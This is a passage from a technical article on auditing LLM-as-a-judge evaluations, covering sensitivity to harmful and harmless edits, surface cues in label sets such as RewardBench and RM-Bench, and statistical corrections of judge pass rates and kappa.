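| MT-Bench | Gemma 3 4B | 49.6–51.2% | 2.4–2.8% | 47.4–53.0% |
| GSM8K | GPT-5.6 Luna | 96.0–96.8% | 0.7% | 41.1–54.9% |
| GSM8K | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 98.0–98.4% | 0.3–0.6% | 48.6–67.6% |
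| GSM8K | Gemma 3 4B | 90.4–90.8% | 3.6–3.9% | 9.2–10.0% |
| Search Arena | GPT-5.6 Luna | 58.0–62.0% | 10.5% | – |
| Search Arena | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 64.1–66.1% | 8.1–8.6% | – |
| Search Arena | Gemma 3 4B | 53.3% | 13.8–16.0% | – |

On MT-Bench, selecting a judge by a cue test alone would have led to the wrong choice. Gemma 3 4B was the least affected by harmless edits, but it was also the least accurate and detected the fewest degradations. DeepSeek V4 Flash was the most affected by harmless edits and did best on the other two measures.

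On GSM8K, DeepSeek V4 Flash was both the most stable judge and the most sensitive, and Gemma was the worst on both measures. Stability and sensitivity therefore went together on this task but in opposite directions on the other. Three judges are too few to establish a pattern, but the results are consistent with the two measures having no fixed relationship.

Gemma's GSM8K results also show that accuracy can be a poor guide to sensitivity. The model was about 90% accurate but detected only about 10% of the degradations. Hassell and colleagues don't report how many of the original solutions were correct, but if about 90% were, a judge that accepted every solution would have been about 90% accurate without detecting any degradations.

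Some of the missed degradations may not have been mistakes by the judge. A model rather than a person checked whether each edit made the answer worse. On a task with only two verdicts, an edit can also make an answer worse without making it wrong. For example, adding an unsupported remark to a correct solution might not justify marking the solution incorrect.

The MT-Bench figures have a different problem. In the run that Hassell and colleagues describe in detail, a score that moved by one point after a harmless edit still counted as stable, but any drop after a harmful edit counted as detection. A fall from 8 to 7 would therefore make the judge look stable after a harmless edit and sensitive after a harmful one. Small random drops could also count as detections. To correct for this, an auditor could compare the detection rate with how often harmless edits lower the score by any amount.

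The same run shows why averages over many kinds of edit can mislead. DeepSeek V4 Flash detected none of the violations of a formatting requirement, although it noticed unmet requirements much more often overall. Reordering the rubric changed 15.9% of its verdicts, while rerunning the same prompt changed 4.0%. One answer's average score fell from 9.5 to 2.0 after the reordering.

### Who writes the edits

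Which model wrote the edits hardly affected the results for harmless edits, which differed by an average of 0.5 percentage points between Qwen3.8-Max and Kimi K3. For harmful edits, the average difference was 7.5 points. On GSM8K, DeepSeek V4 Flash detected 48.6% of the harmful edits that Qwen wrote and 67.6% of those that Kimi wrote.

Hassell and colleagues suggest that the choice of model matters more for harmful edits than for harmless ones. Kimi may have introduced errors that were more serious or more obvious, or more of its edits may have made the answer worse. The detection rates alone don't show which of these explanations is right.

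A detection rate therefore depends on how hard the edits are to notice. The three judges ranked in the same order on both sets of edits, so comparing judges on the same edits seems safer than comparing rates from different studies. Comparing the 31.9% from Chen and colleagues with the 41% to 69% that the two stronger judges reached here gives little evidence about whether judges have improved, because the first experiment used subtle changes to single sentences and the second included missing content and refusals.

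### When a simulator supplies the correct verdict

People don't have to confirm an edit's effect if a computer can determine it. *Towards Reliable VLM Judges* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested vision-language models, which process images as well as text, on small simulated worlds where an agent might have to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. For each successful run, the researchers changed something in the world, such as the position of the goal, so that the agent failed when the same actions were replayed. The simulator determined both outcomes.

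The judges saw each run as a series of pictures, along with a successful example that showed what the task was. Zhang and colleagues counted how often a judge both accepted a successful run and rejected its matching failure. This measure avoids the problem with averaging S and R, because a judge that always gives the same verdict scores zero.

| Judge (432 pairs) | Successes accepted | Failures rejected | Both correct |
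|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 97.2% | 63.7% | 61.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.0% | 53.0% | 32.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 11.3% | 93.3% | 8.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | 100% | 0% | 0% |

Qwen3-32B accepted every run, like the constant judge in the proof, and its accuracy was 50% because half the runs were successful. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rejected 93.3% of the failures but also almost 89% of the successes, so it barely distinguished between them.

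GPT-5.4's results show why direction matters. If all its answers were valid, the figures imply that its verdicts differed in about 39% of the pairs. In about 7% of the pairs, the judge got the direction wrong, rejecting the success and accepting the failure. R would count all of these differences as sensitivity.

Small tests predicted these results poorly. In an earlier test with 12 pairs, Gemini 3 Flash got both verdicts right in only 2 (16.7%) and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 3 (25%), which would have made Claude Sonnet 4.6 look like the better judge.

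A judge can miss a change because it fails to detect it or detects it but misapplies the criterion. To separate the two, Zhang and colleagues replaced the pictures with a written list of relevant facts about each run, leaving out the goal and the outcome. Across 98 pairs, the share with both verdicts correct rose from 46.9% to 76.5% for GPT-5.4 and from 60.2% to 92.9% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. This suggests that much of the problem was in reading the pictures. The evidence is weaker for GPT-5.4, because its improvement was no longer clearly above zero when the analysis allowed for differences among the simulated environments.

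The form of the prompt also mattered. On the same 98 pairs, Claude Sonnet 4.6 got both verdicts right for 22.4% of pairs with a direct question and 54.1% with a structured verdict, but only 36.7% when it also had to give a structured rationale. For GPT-5.4, the structured verdict was the worst of the three prompts, at 26.5%. An auditor therefore can't assume that asking for more reasoning will make a judge more sensitive, or that a prompt that helps one judge will help another.

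### Building and confirming harmful edits

Most rubrics have no simulator that gives the correct verdict, so an auditor has to write the edits and have people confirm them. The shop's rubric for answers about returns is one example.

1. List the requirements and write at least one edit that breaks each of them. The shop's table of cues already includes some, and others could change "30 days" to "60 days" or remove the refund method.
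2. Start with answers that deserve to pass, and break one requirement at a time. Also include some failing answers and repair them, for example by adding a missing deadline. Otherwise, a judge that lowers its score after any edit will look sensitive.
3. Make the harmful edits resemble the harmless ones in length and style. Chen and colleagues told the editing model to stay within 10% of the original length and keep the same register. When length is part of the rubric, pair the edit with a harmless one of similar size that stays within the limit.
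4. Use a different model from the judge to write the edits, and record which one. If possible, use two, since the detection rate can depend heavily on the writer.
5. Ask at least three people to apply the rubric to both versions, blind and in random order as in a cue test, with harmful and harmless edits mixed together. Let people answer that both deserve the same verdict or that they can't tell, and ask them to quote the words that make the difference.
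6. Set the required level of agreement in advance. Drop any kind of edit that falls below it, and any single edit whose effect the majority doesn't confirm.
7. Run the judge as in a cue test, but on both kinds of edit. If it can give scores, choose a pass mark that meets the minimum S, then report R for each kind of edit.

In an early version of their experiment, Chen and colleagues tried to save annotators' time by first using a model to remove edits that it judged to make no difference. The model rejected all 12 of the commitment edits that the researchers had verified. In its notes, it recorded each change but classed it as unimportant. Filtering this way would have kept only the edits that models already detect, making the judges look more sensitive than they are.

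A model can still check simpler properties, such as whether an edit changed a number that should have stayed the same. In the final version, Chen and colleagues used the checking model for tasks like this, and recorded its judgments of overstatement without acting on them. It flagged a broader claim in 24.1% of the scope edits and 8.8% of the commitment edits.

The number of confirmed edits limits how precisely an auditor can measure R. With 100 edits and an R of about 0.3, the 95% interval extends about 9 percentage points either way. The interval will be wider if several edits are made to the same answer, because a judge that misreads that answer may miss all of them.

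## Checking the labels used to validate a judge

Testing a judge with edited answers takes a lot of work, so developers more often compare its verdicts with a label set, a collection of items that already have accepted verdicts. A judge can agree with most of the labels without measuring the construct, because the labels themselves can correlate with a cue. If the longer answer is preferred in 80% of the pairs, a judge that only compares lengths will agree with 80% of the labels, so that agreement rate alone doesn't show whether a judge reads the answers.

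Label sets pick up spurious cues from the way people build them. An easy way to make a preference pair is to take answers from a strong model and a weak one, and label the strong model's answer as better. *RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024), a widely used test for reward models, includes 100 examples that pair an answer from GPT-4 Turbo with one from the much weaker Alpaca 7B. People checked the labels, but the two models' answers may also differ in length, vocabulary and formatting, so a judge could pick the right answer by recognising the stronger model's style.

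### Tests that hid part of the input

Researchers found this problem by 2018 in language-inference datasets, where a model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise implies the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. The task makes no sense without the premise, but Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses alone in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018). *Avoiding the Hypothesis-Only Bias in Natural Language Inference via Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2020) reports that such classifiers were right up to 67% of the time on SNLI, one of the main datasets, compared with 34% for always giving the most common label.

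The classifier could do this because of how crowd workers wrote the hypotheses. For example, one premise describes a woman selling bamboo sticks on a loading dock, and the contradicting hypothesis is that she is "not taking money for any of her sticks". Adding "not" is an easy way to contradict a sentence, so the word alone suggests the label. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) lists "not", "nobody", "no" and "never" as the main signs of contradiction for a model that sees only the hypothesis.

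In *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) trained a model on only the hypotheses from each of ten datasets. On six of them, the model did significantly better than always giving the most common label. They recommended comparing every new model with a version that sees only the hypothesis.

Having a language model write the data doesn't solve the problem. In *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024), a hypothesis-only classifier trained on SNLI scored 72% on SNLI and 88% on a set GPT-4 wrote.

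A small gap between a full model and one that sees only part of the input can mean that the labels follow a cue, but it can also mean that the items are too hard for the full model. In the second round of *Adversarial NLI* (2019), a set of deliberately difficult items, a model that read both sentences scored 43.3% and a hypothesis-only model scored 42.6%. The paper attributes this small gap to the difficulty of the items. Comparing the partial-input model with people avoids the ambiguity if people can do the task.

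### Validation power

Chen and colleagues apply this idea to label sets for judges. They define the validation power of a label set as

validation power = human agreement − agreement of the best surface-only predictor

Human agreement is how often people who do the task themselves arrive at the recorded label. A surface-only predictor is a simple model that is given features such as length and punctuation, but not the content that reflects the quality being measured. Headroom is human agreement minus the predictor's agreement with the same labels. It is the range of agreement that a judge can't reach using those surface features alone.

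Suppose that people agree with the labels of a set 81% of the time, an assumed figure, and that the best surface-only predictor reaches 67.4%. The headroom is 13.6 percentage points. A judge that agrees with 75% of the labels is 25 points above chance, which sounds substantial, but it is only 7.6 points above the predictor and has covered just over half of the headroom. (Chen and colleagues use agreement corrected for chance. With two equally common labels, the correction doubles every difference but leaves the judge's share of the headroom unchanged.)

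The judge's 75% agreement with the labels could still come from very different behavior. It might be right on 75% of the pairs that the predictor gets right and 75% of those that the predictor gets wrong. Or it might be right on 95% of the pairs that the predictor gets right but only about a third of the others, in which case it usually picks the wrong answer when surface form is misleading. An auditor can distinguish these cases by reporting accuracy separately for the pairs that the predictor gets wrong. Even a good judge may do somewhat worse on those pairs, because mistaken labels are likely to be more common among them.

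A judge can also agree with people more often than they agree with each other. If two people each independently choose the more popular answer 90% of the time, they agree on 82% of pairs. A judge that always chooses the popular answer agrees with each of them 90% of the time. This may be why Norman and colleagues found judges that matched up to 85% of the human votes in MT-Bench, more than the 81% assumed here.

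### Single answers and pairs

Validation power depends on whether the judge is given answers singly or in pairs, because some cues are visible only in a comparison. Suppose the shorter answer is always preferred. The two answers to an easy question have 30 and 50 words, and those to a hard question have 300 and 400. A predictor given both answers to a question can pick the shorter one every time, but if it is given only the 50-word answer, it can't determine whether that answer is the shorter one. The baseline should therefore be given the answers in the same form as the judge.

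### The audit of public label sets

Chen and colleagues measured how well surface form predicts the labels in five public sets. They used three kinds of predictor:

- One sees only the length of the answer.
- One sees ten simple measures, including the number of line breaks and punctuation marks, the average word length, and the rates of digits, capitals, hedges such as "may" and absolute words such as "always".
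- One sees short sequences of characters. This can reveal some content, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge, since a word like "sorry" is only five characters long.

Each predictor learned from part of a set and made predictions for the rest. Items from the same source were kept in the same part, so that a predictor couldn't rely on recognising a topic. The table gives results for the four public sets that contain pairs, and for a set of scientific texts in which the label depends on how each text was generated. In the last two columns, 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

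| Label set | Source of the labels | Pairs | Labels recovered in pairs | Agreement above chance, pairs | Same, single answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | Role in the pair | 2,985 | 62.4% | 0.249 | 0.303 |
| RewardBench 2 | Role in the pair | 5,926 | 62.4% | 0.248 | 0.200 |
| RM-Bench | Role in the pair | 3,981 | 54.7% | 0.095 | 0.221 |
| MT-Bench | Human votes | 2,575 | 67.4% | 0.348 | 0.300 |
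| Comparison set | How the text was generated | 5,078 | 99.6% | 0.993 | 0.993 |

Agreement on the comparison set, which some of the same researchers built, is no evidence that a judge understands the texts. The public sets are much less extreme, but the audit doesn't establish their validation power because Chen and colleagues report no human agreement for them.

To check that the results weren't due to chance or a fault in the procedure, Chen and colleagues shuffled the labels and retrained the predictors. Shuffled labels have no connection to the answers, so agreement should fall to about zero. Agreement was never above 0.026 in pairs, well below even the 0.095 for RM-Bench.

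They also conclude that the public sets look sound when answers appear singly but much less sound when they appear in pairs. They reach this conclusion partly because they compare figures on two different scales, 0.300 for single MT-Bench answers and 67.4% for pairs. On the same scale, the MT-Bench figure rises from 0.300 for single answers to 0.348 for pairs, and RewardBench and RM-Bench were easier to predict from single answers than from pairs.

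The reported accuracies on pairs for those two sets, 62.4% and 54.7%, may even be too low. Half of their answers are preferred and half rejected, so 0.303 and 0.221 correspond to accuracies of about 65% and 61% on single answers. A predictor that scored both answers in a pair this way and chose the one with the higher score would normally do at least as well on pairs.

A high figure doesn't mean that judges use the cue. Each predictor learned from its own set's labels, which a prompted judge usually hasn't done. Chen and colleagues therefore tested whether a predictor trained on one set worked on another. Only 2 of the 20 possible combinations had enough label categories in common for this test. Agreement above chance was only 0.157 and 0.109, so much of what the predictors had learned was specific to one set. The test could have covered more combinations if it had used pairs, since the labels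 in all four paired sets record which answer is better.

### A limit on length in RewardBench

Because reward models tend to favor long answers, Lambert and colleagues designed RewardBench so that the preferred answers were about as long as the rejected ones or shorter. In one group of 95 pairs, the preferred answers come from a model whose answers average 1,790 characters, and the rejected ones come from a model that averages 1,774. More than ten reward models were at least 90% accurate on this group, so they could evidently find the better answer without much help from average length.

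Across the whole set, however, the preferred answer is longer in only 40.3% of pairs. Chen and colleagues conclude that always choosing the shorter answer is correct on the other 59.7%. This figure may be slightly too high because it counts any ties as correct, and about a third of the pairs are correct and faulty versions of the same code, which often differ by only a word or two. Still, the limit on length seems to have created a new cue in the opposite direction.

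A judge would therefore gain points on RewardBench for favoring short answers and lose points for favoring long ones. Someone who picks the highest-scoring judge could end up with one that penalizes useful detail.

Authorship, like length, is a possible cue. The 447 mathematics pairs contrast reference answers with incorrect answers from a language model, so a judge might choose correctly by recognising who wrote an answer, without checking the mathematics. Lambert and colleagues acknowledge that formats in the reasoning section may contain spurious correlations.

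Making the items harder doesn't necessarily remove the cues. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) used new human-written prompts, and reward models scored about 20 points lower on average than on the original RewardBench. The surface-only predictor recovered 62.4% of the labels in pairs, the same share as before.

### Crossing content with style in RM-Bench

A better design makes each style equally common among right and wrong answers. For example, a correct and a wrong answer to the same question could each have a short and a long version, which makes four possible correct-wrong pairs. When both answers in a pair are the same length, a rule based on length does no better than chance.

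| Correct answer | Wrong answer | "Choose the shorter" | "Choose the longer" | Allowed if the correct answer can't be longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | Short | Guess | Guess | Yes |
| Short | Long | Right | Wrong | Yes |
| Long | Short | Wrong | Right | No |
| Long | Long | Guess | Guess | Yes |

With all four pairs, both rules are right half the time on average. The limit removes the one pair in which choosing the shorter answer is wrong, which raises that rule's accuracy to 67% and lowers the other's to 33%. Crossing works because for every pair in which preferring one length gives the right choice, there is another in which the same preference gives the wrong one.

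*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) uses this design with three styles: concise, detailed plain text, and detailed text with Markdown formatting. Each of its 1,327 prompts has a correct and a wrong answer in all three styles, which gives nine possible pairs. In most cases, GPT-4o wrote both answers, so the judge can't simply look for the stronger model's style.

One prompt concerns Schrödinger's cat, a thought experiment in quantum physics. The correct answer says that it illustrates superposition, and the wrong answer replaces "superposition" with "entanglement". One reward model gave the correct answer 4.48 and the wrong one 4.47, so the error barely changed the score. Adding a clause to the wrong answer raised its score to 4.66.

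RM-Bench reports accuracy at three levels. Pairs are easy if the correct answer has the more elaborate style, normal if the styles match, and hard if the wrong answer has the more elaborate style. A judge that always followed style would score 100%, 50% and 0%, for an average of 50%. Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, which had the highest average of the models tested in 2024, scored 89.0%, 74.7% and 46.6%. SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct scored 57.5%, 67.6% and 69.4%, so it seems to have favored simpler answers. If the test had included only hard pairs, that preference would have looked like the ability to judge content.

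Crossing removes only the cues the designers cross. Among the detailed plain-text answers to chat questions, the wrong ones average 406 tokens and the correct ones 351, so choosing the shorter answer may still help a judge when both answers are in that style. GPT-4o made the concise answers by summarising the detailed ones, and a summary could omit the error that made the original answer wrong.

Chen and colleagues attribute RM-Bench's low figure of 54.7% to its crossed design. That design gives nine pairs per prompt, or 11,943 pairs for 1,327 prompts, but the audit used only 3,981, exactly three per prompt. It therefore probably used only the pairs with matching styles. If so, the result shows that a surface-only predictor has little to use when styles match, but it doesn't test the effect of crossing them.

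### Correct labels can still be uninformative

A label that a simple model can predict may still be correct. Every label in the comparison set could be correct, even though surface form predicts 99.6% of them. If they are, a judge that agrees with the labels is giving correct verdicts, and an auditor who discards the set is losing good data.

Labels used for validation must separate good judges from bad ones, and even correct labels can fail to do this. Suppose a teacher prints every true statement in a quiz in bold. Even with a correct answer key, a student can get full marks by marking the bold statements without reading them. The teacher will discover this only when a quiz has no bold type. Similarly, a judge can agree with correct labels by following a cue.

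Norman and colleagues' results show that some label sets separate judges much better than others. Their 21 judges agreed with 78.8% to 85.1% of the labels in MT-Bench, but with 64.5% to 96.4% of the correctness labels in JudgeBench. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth on MT-Bench, with 84.1%, and twentieth on JudgeBench, with 66.4%. Surface cues may not be the reason the ranges differ, because disagreement among the human voters can also limit the range on MT-Bench, and the audit didn't include JudgeBench.

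A set with recoverable labels can still be useful. Malik and colleagues report that scores on RewardBench 2 correlate highly with how well reward models work in practice. Liu, Yao and colleagues report that RM-Bench scores have a correlation of 0.55 with the performance of the language models trained on the rewards, compared with 0.21 for the original RewardBench. However, they used only four reward models, and neither correlation was statistically significant.

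Human votes don't guarantee high validation power either. Chen and colleagues expected them to be harder to predict than labels that come from a text's role in a pair, but MT-Bench, which uses human votes, was the easiest public set to predict in pairs. They suggest that their theory may be incomplete or that people may largely choose by length. Choosing by length is a fault only if length isn't part of what the labels are meant to measure.

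### Auditing a label set

Chen and colleagues provide a short checklist for people who validate judges. With some additions from the cases above, the procedure is as follows.

1. Record how each item got its label. If the label depends on which model or prompt produced the text, have people label a sample without knowing its origin.
2. Randomise the order of paired answers. RewardBench always lists the preferred answer first, so Norman and colleagues had to do this before testing their judges.
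3. Train several surface-only predictors, starting with length alone. Show them answers in the same form as the judge will see them, and keep all answers to one question together when dividing the data into training and test sets.
4. Shuffle the labels and repeat the training. If agreement stays clearly above chance, look for a fault in the procedure.
5. Have people do the same task and compare their verdicts with the labels. If they agree on 81% of 200 items, the 95% interval extends about 5 points either way, so a headroom of 13.6 points could really be about 8 or 19.
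6. Report the judge's agreement beside the human and surface-only figures. If the intervals for those two overlap, the set can't show whether the judge does more than follow surface cues.
7. If the headroom is small, add pairs in which the cue points to the wrong answer until it is right only half the time, then train the predictors again to check for other cues.
8. When releasing the set, include the record of how each item got its label so that others can repeat the audit.

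## Errors that remain when a judge ignores the cues

A judge can pass every cue test and still give wrong verdicts. It may be unable to solve the problem it is grading, apply a rubric other than the stated one, or change its verdict from one run to the next. Its mistakes may also favor one of the systems being compared. Ignoring a cue can even make a judge less accurate, if the cue was a useful sign of quality and the judge couldn't assess that quality directly.

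### How error rates distort a comparison

Suppose that a judge passes 85% of good outputs and 25% of bad ones, whatever their length, format or order. System A's outputs are good 60% of the time and system B's 70% of the time. The judge's pass rates are then

A: 0.60 × 85% + 0.40 × 25% = 61%

B: 0.70 × 85% + 0.30 × 25% = 67%

A gap of 10 percentage points looks like 6, although the systems are still in the right order.

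But the two systems may make different kinds of mistakes. If A's errors are subtler and the judge passes 40% of its bad outputs, A's pass rate rises to 67%, the same as B's. If the judge passes 50% of them, A's pass rate is 71% and A looks like the better system. Reordering or reformatting the outputs wouldn't reveal the problem.

### Correcting a pass rate

The distortion can be reversed if the error rates are known. Let θ be the true share of good outputs, t the share of good outputs that the judge passes, f the share of bad outputs that it passes, and p its overall pass rate. Then

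p = tθ + f(1 − θ) = f + (t − f)θ

and solving for θ gives

θ = (p − f)/(t − f)

For A, this is (0.61 − 0.25)/0.60 = 0.60, and for B it is (0.67 − 0.25)/0.60 = 0.70. Rogan and Gladen published the formula in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test. Statisticians call t the sensitivity of the test and 1 − f its specificity. Sensitivity here applies to unedited outputs, unlike R, which measures the response to harmful edits.

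*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies the formula to automated judges and shows that the raw pass rate is too high for weak systems and too low for strong ones. With the error rates above, the two kinds of mistake cancel when 62.5% of outputs are good. A is close to that share, so its raw pass rate is off by only 1 percentage point, but a system with 20% good outputs would have a raw pass rate of 37%.

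In practice, t and f come from a calibration set, a sample of outputs that both people and the judge have graded. If the judge grades n outputs, and the calibration set contains m₁ good outputs and m₀ bad ones, the variance of the corrected rate is approximately

[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² · f(1 − f)/m₀ + θ² · t(1 − t)/m₁] / (t − f)²

The terms in the numerator reflect uncertainty about p, f and t. Dividing by (t − f)² magnifies all of it.

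Suppose the judge grades 1,000 of A's outputs, and people label another 200, of which 120 are good and 80 bad. The 95% interval for A's corrected rate extends about 10 points either way, compared with 3 for the raw rate. Grading a million more outputs with the judge would only narrow the corrected interval to about 9 points either way, because most of the uncertainty comes from the 200 labels.

The 200 human labels alone would give an interval of about 7 points either way, so correcting the judge's pass rate here gives a less precise estimate than ignoring the judge. Lee and colleagues work out when their method beats human labels alone, which depends on t, f and θ.

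Another method, PPI++, starts from the labels and uses the judge to refine them:

θ = share of good outputs among those labelled + λ × (judge's pass rate on the other outputs − its pass rate on those labelled)

The weight λ depends on how closely the verdicts track the labels. For A, the best weight is about 0.5, and the interval extends just under 6 points either way. If the judge is useless, λ falls toward 0 and the estimate relies almost entirely on the labels.

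The Rogan-Gladen formula is attractive mainly because a developer could measure t and f once and reuse them for many systems, whereas PPI++ generally requires labels for each system.

### When the correction fails

The formula divides by zero when t equals f. A judge that approves everything has t = f = 1, so no correction can recover anything from its verdicts. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) requires t and f to differ, and also assumes the calibration sample is independent of the outputs under evaluation.

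A judge can miss most failures without anyone noticing. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examines a judge that looks for failures by transaction agents and catches only about a fifth of the known failure patterns. In one batch it reported no failures at all. That zero can't be corrected, and it sets no upper limit on the true failure rate unless people check some of the cases themselves.

Small calibration sets cause a different problem. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) used a judge to check whether items recommended by language models were in a catalog. For one catalog, an error rate was estimated from only three labels, and three of the four corrected rates were negative.

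The same paper shows that a judge can estimate an overall rate well while getting individual verdicts wrong. Its judge made 8 errors in one direction and 16 in the other, which partly cancelled, so the overall rate shifted by only 4 points. In the example above, about 16% of the outputs that the judge passes for A are bad, and the correction formula can't identify which ones.

The most serious failure occurs when the judge's error rates differ between systems. Lee and colleagues argue that their estimate stays unbiased even when the calibration set differs from the outputs under evaluation. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, points out that this is true only if the verdict depends on whether the output is good and not, for instance, on which model wrote it. The estimate therefore stays unbiased if the proportion of bad outputs changes, but it can become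 biased if the outputs are bad in different ways.

When the judge passes half of A's bad outputs, the raw rates are 71% for A and 67% for B. Correcting both with f = 0.25 gives 77% and 70%, so A's false lead grows from 4 points to nearly 7. Correcting A's rate with its own error rates would give the right answer, (0.71 − 0.50)/(0.85 − 0.50) = 0.60.

Fiedler measured how much error rates can differ, using two judges and two models' answers to MMLU-Pro exam questions. The table shows t − f, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that can't tell good answers from bad.

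| Subject | Judge | t − f on Gemma 3 12B's answers | t − f on Qwen 2.5 7B's answers | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math | Mistral Large | 0.397 | 0.516 | −0.119 (−0.253 to 0.016) |
| Math | Gemma 4 31B | 0.642 | 0.671 | −0.030 (−0.140 to 0.082) |
| Biology | Mistral Large | 0.094 | 0.382 | −0.289 (−0.456 to −0.125) |
| Biology | Gemma 4 31B | 0.181 | 0.528 | −0.347 (−0.505 to −0.190) |

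In biology, both judges were much worse at grading Gemma 3's answers than Qwen's. Mistral Large could barely tell Gemma 3's right answers from its wrong ones. In one comparison Fiedler reports, using the same judge error rates for both models favored the worse model with high confidence. Even in math, where the models' true accuracy differed by only 0.3 points, Mistral Large's raw verdicts showed a 4.6-point gap in the opposite direction.

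Fiedler recommends reporting t − f for each system before reusing any error rates. Reuse requires similar values, but systems with similar values can still have different error rates. If the judge passed 95% of A's good outputs and 35% of its bad ones, t − f would still be 0.60, but the judge would pass 71% of A's outputs overall. Checking for such differences requires labels from every system, which eliminates much of the labeling that reuse saves.

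### Agreement beyond chance

Many validation studies report only how often a judge agrees with the labels. Part of that agreement is luck, and Cohen's kappa is the usual way to discount it:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement)/(1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often two raters would agree if each kept the same mix of verdicts but assigned them at random. When two labels are equally common, chance agreement is 50%, so a judge that matches the label on 75% of items has a kappa of (0.75 − 0.50)/0.50 = 0.5.

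Norman and colleagues calculated both figures for their 21 judges on MT-Bench, JudgeBench and RewardBench. They ran the study in March and April 2026 and collected about 541,000 judgments in total. The table shows nine of the judges. Repeatability is a coefficient that equals 1 if a judge always gives the same verdict on the same input. Position bias is how far the share of verdicts favoring the first answer is from 50% when each pair is shown in both orders.

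| Judge | Kappa on MT-Bench (rank) | Kappa on JudgeBench (rank) | Repeatability on MT-Bench | Position bias on MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.511 (1) | 0.841 (2) | 0.977 | 0.038 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.489 (2) | 0.875 (1) | 0.958 | 0.004 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.486 (3) | 0.545 (13) | 0.916 | 0.094 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.465 (5) | 0.283 (20) | 0.954 | 0.057 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.437 (14) | 0.578 (12) | 0.988 | 0.125 |
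| Minimax M2.7 | 0.430 (17) | 0.715 (5) | 0.888 | 0.020 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.406 (18) | 0.289 (19) | 0.992 | 0.192 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 0.392 (20) | 0.271 (21) | – | 0.058 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.376 (21) | 0.372 (16) | 0.889 | 0.013 |

On JudgeBench, kappa ranged from 0.271 to 0.875, while on MT-Bench all 21 judges fell between 0.376 and 0.511. Adjacent judges in the MT-Bench ranking were less than 0.01 apart on average, so a small difference could move a judge several places. The benchmarks also differ in what they measure, since MT-Bench tests agreement with preferences and JudgeBench tests correctness. Between the two, Minimax M2.7 rose 12 places and Llama 3.3 70B fell 15 (14 in the abstract), the largest shift.

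GPT-5.4-mini had very little position bias but the lowest kappa on MT-Bench. Reversing the order of the answers changed its verdict in 13.7% of pairs, but the changes went both ways and nearly canceled out.

Norman and colleagues' main claim about kappa needs correcting. They attribute the judges' gaps of 34 to 41 points between raw agreement and kappa to chance agreement. Gemini 3.1 Pro, for example, agreed with 84.9% of the MT-Bench labels but had a kappa of 0.511. If MT-Bench had three balanced labels (first answer, second answer and tie), as they describe, chance agreement would be one third and kappa would be about 0.77. With two equally common labels, kappa would be about 0.70. A kappa of 0.511 requires chance agreement of 69%, which with two labels means that one of them makes up about 81% of the verdicts.

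Ties are the most likely explanation. The agreement figure excludes pairs that people called a tie, and nothing in the paper indicates that kappa does too. If kappa covers every pair, a value of 0.511 corresponds to agreement on about 67% of them. That would happen if, for example, a quarter of the pairs were ties and the judge matched people on 15% of those and 84.9% of the rest.

The JudgeBench figures are inconsistent too. Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with more labels than Claude Opus 4.6 (96.4% against 95.6%) but had a lower kappa. Because both judges matched nearly all of the same labels, their chance agreement should be nearly equal, yet the reported figures imply 77% for Gemini and 65% for Claude. Agreement and kappa therefore seem to have been calculated from different sets of verdicts on this benchmark too. Recalculating both from the individual verdicts would settle this. Until then, the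 gap between them is a poor measure of how much agreement is due to chance, although kappa should still be usable for comparing judges on one benchmark.

### Problems the judge cannot solve

A judge can sometimes grade an answer to a problem it couldn't solve. Anyone who can multiply can confirm that 83 × 97 = 8,051, but finding those factors from 8,051 takes more work. However, noticing that a proof has left out a case can be as hard as writing the proof.

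JudgeBench indirectly tests whether judges can check an answer, because picking the correct one requires some ability to do so. Scores on it vary widely, which suggests that many judges lack that ability. But Norman and colleagues turned off or limited step-by-step reasoning in models such as GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, so these results may understate what the models can do.

Difficulty also seems to make judges more dependent on cues. Llama 3.3 70B changed its verdict when the order of the answers changed in 7.7% of MT-Bench pairs and 25.3% of pairs in JudgeBench, which is harder. The average rate across judges rose from 9.9% to 17.3%. But Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which did best on JudgeBench, were slightly less affected by order there than on MT-Bench. A judge that passes a position test on easy items may therefore fail it on hard ones.

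*When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) cites evidence that judges without a reference answer tend to accept too many wrong answers. This would fit the earlier finding that judges sometimes prefer their own wrong answers on questions they struggle with. Neither result isolates the effect of a judge being unable to solve the problem. A more direct test would have several judges answer each problem before grading other answers to it, then compare the judges that solved it with those that didn't. Using the same problem matters because hard problems may also be hard to grade for other reasons.

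An answer key makes grading much easier. In *KCSAT-ML* (2026), GPT-5 compared models' answers to exam problems with the official answers. A simple program could also check 70,431 of the models' answers, and GPT-5 agreed with it on 99.31% of them. All of these problems had whole-number answers, so GPT-5 only had to recognise the same number in different wording.

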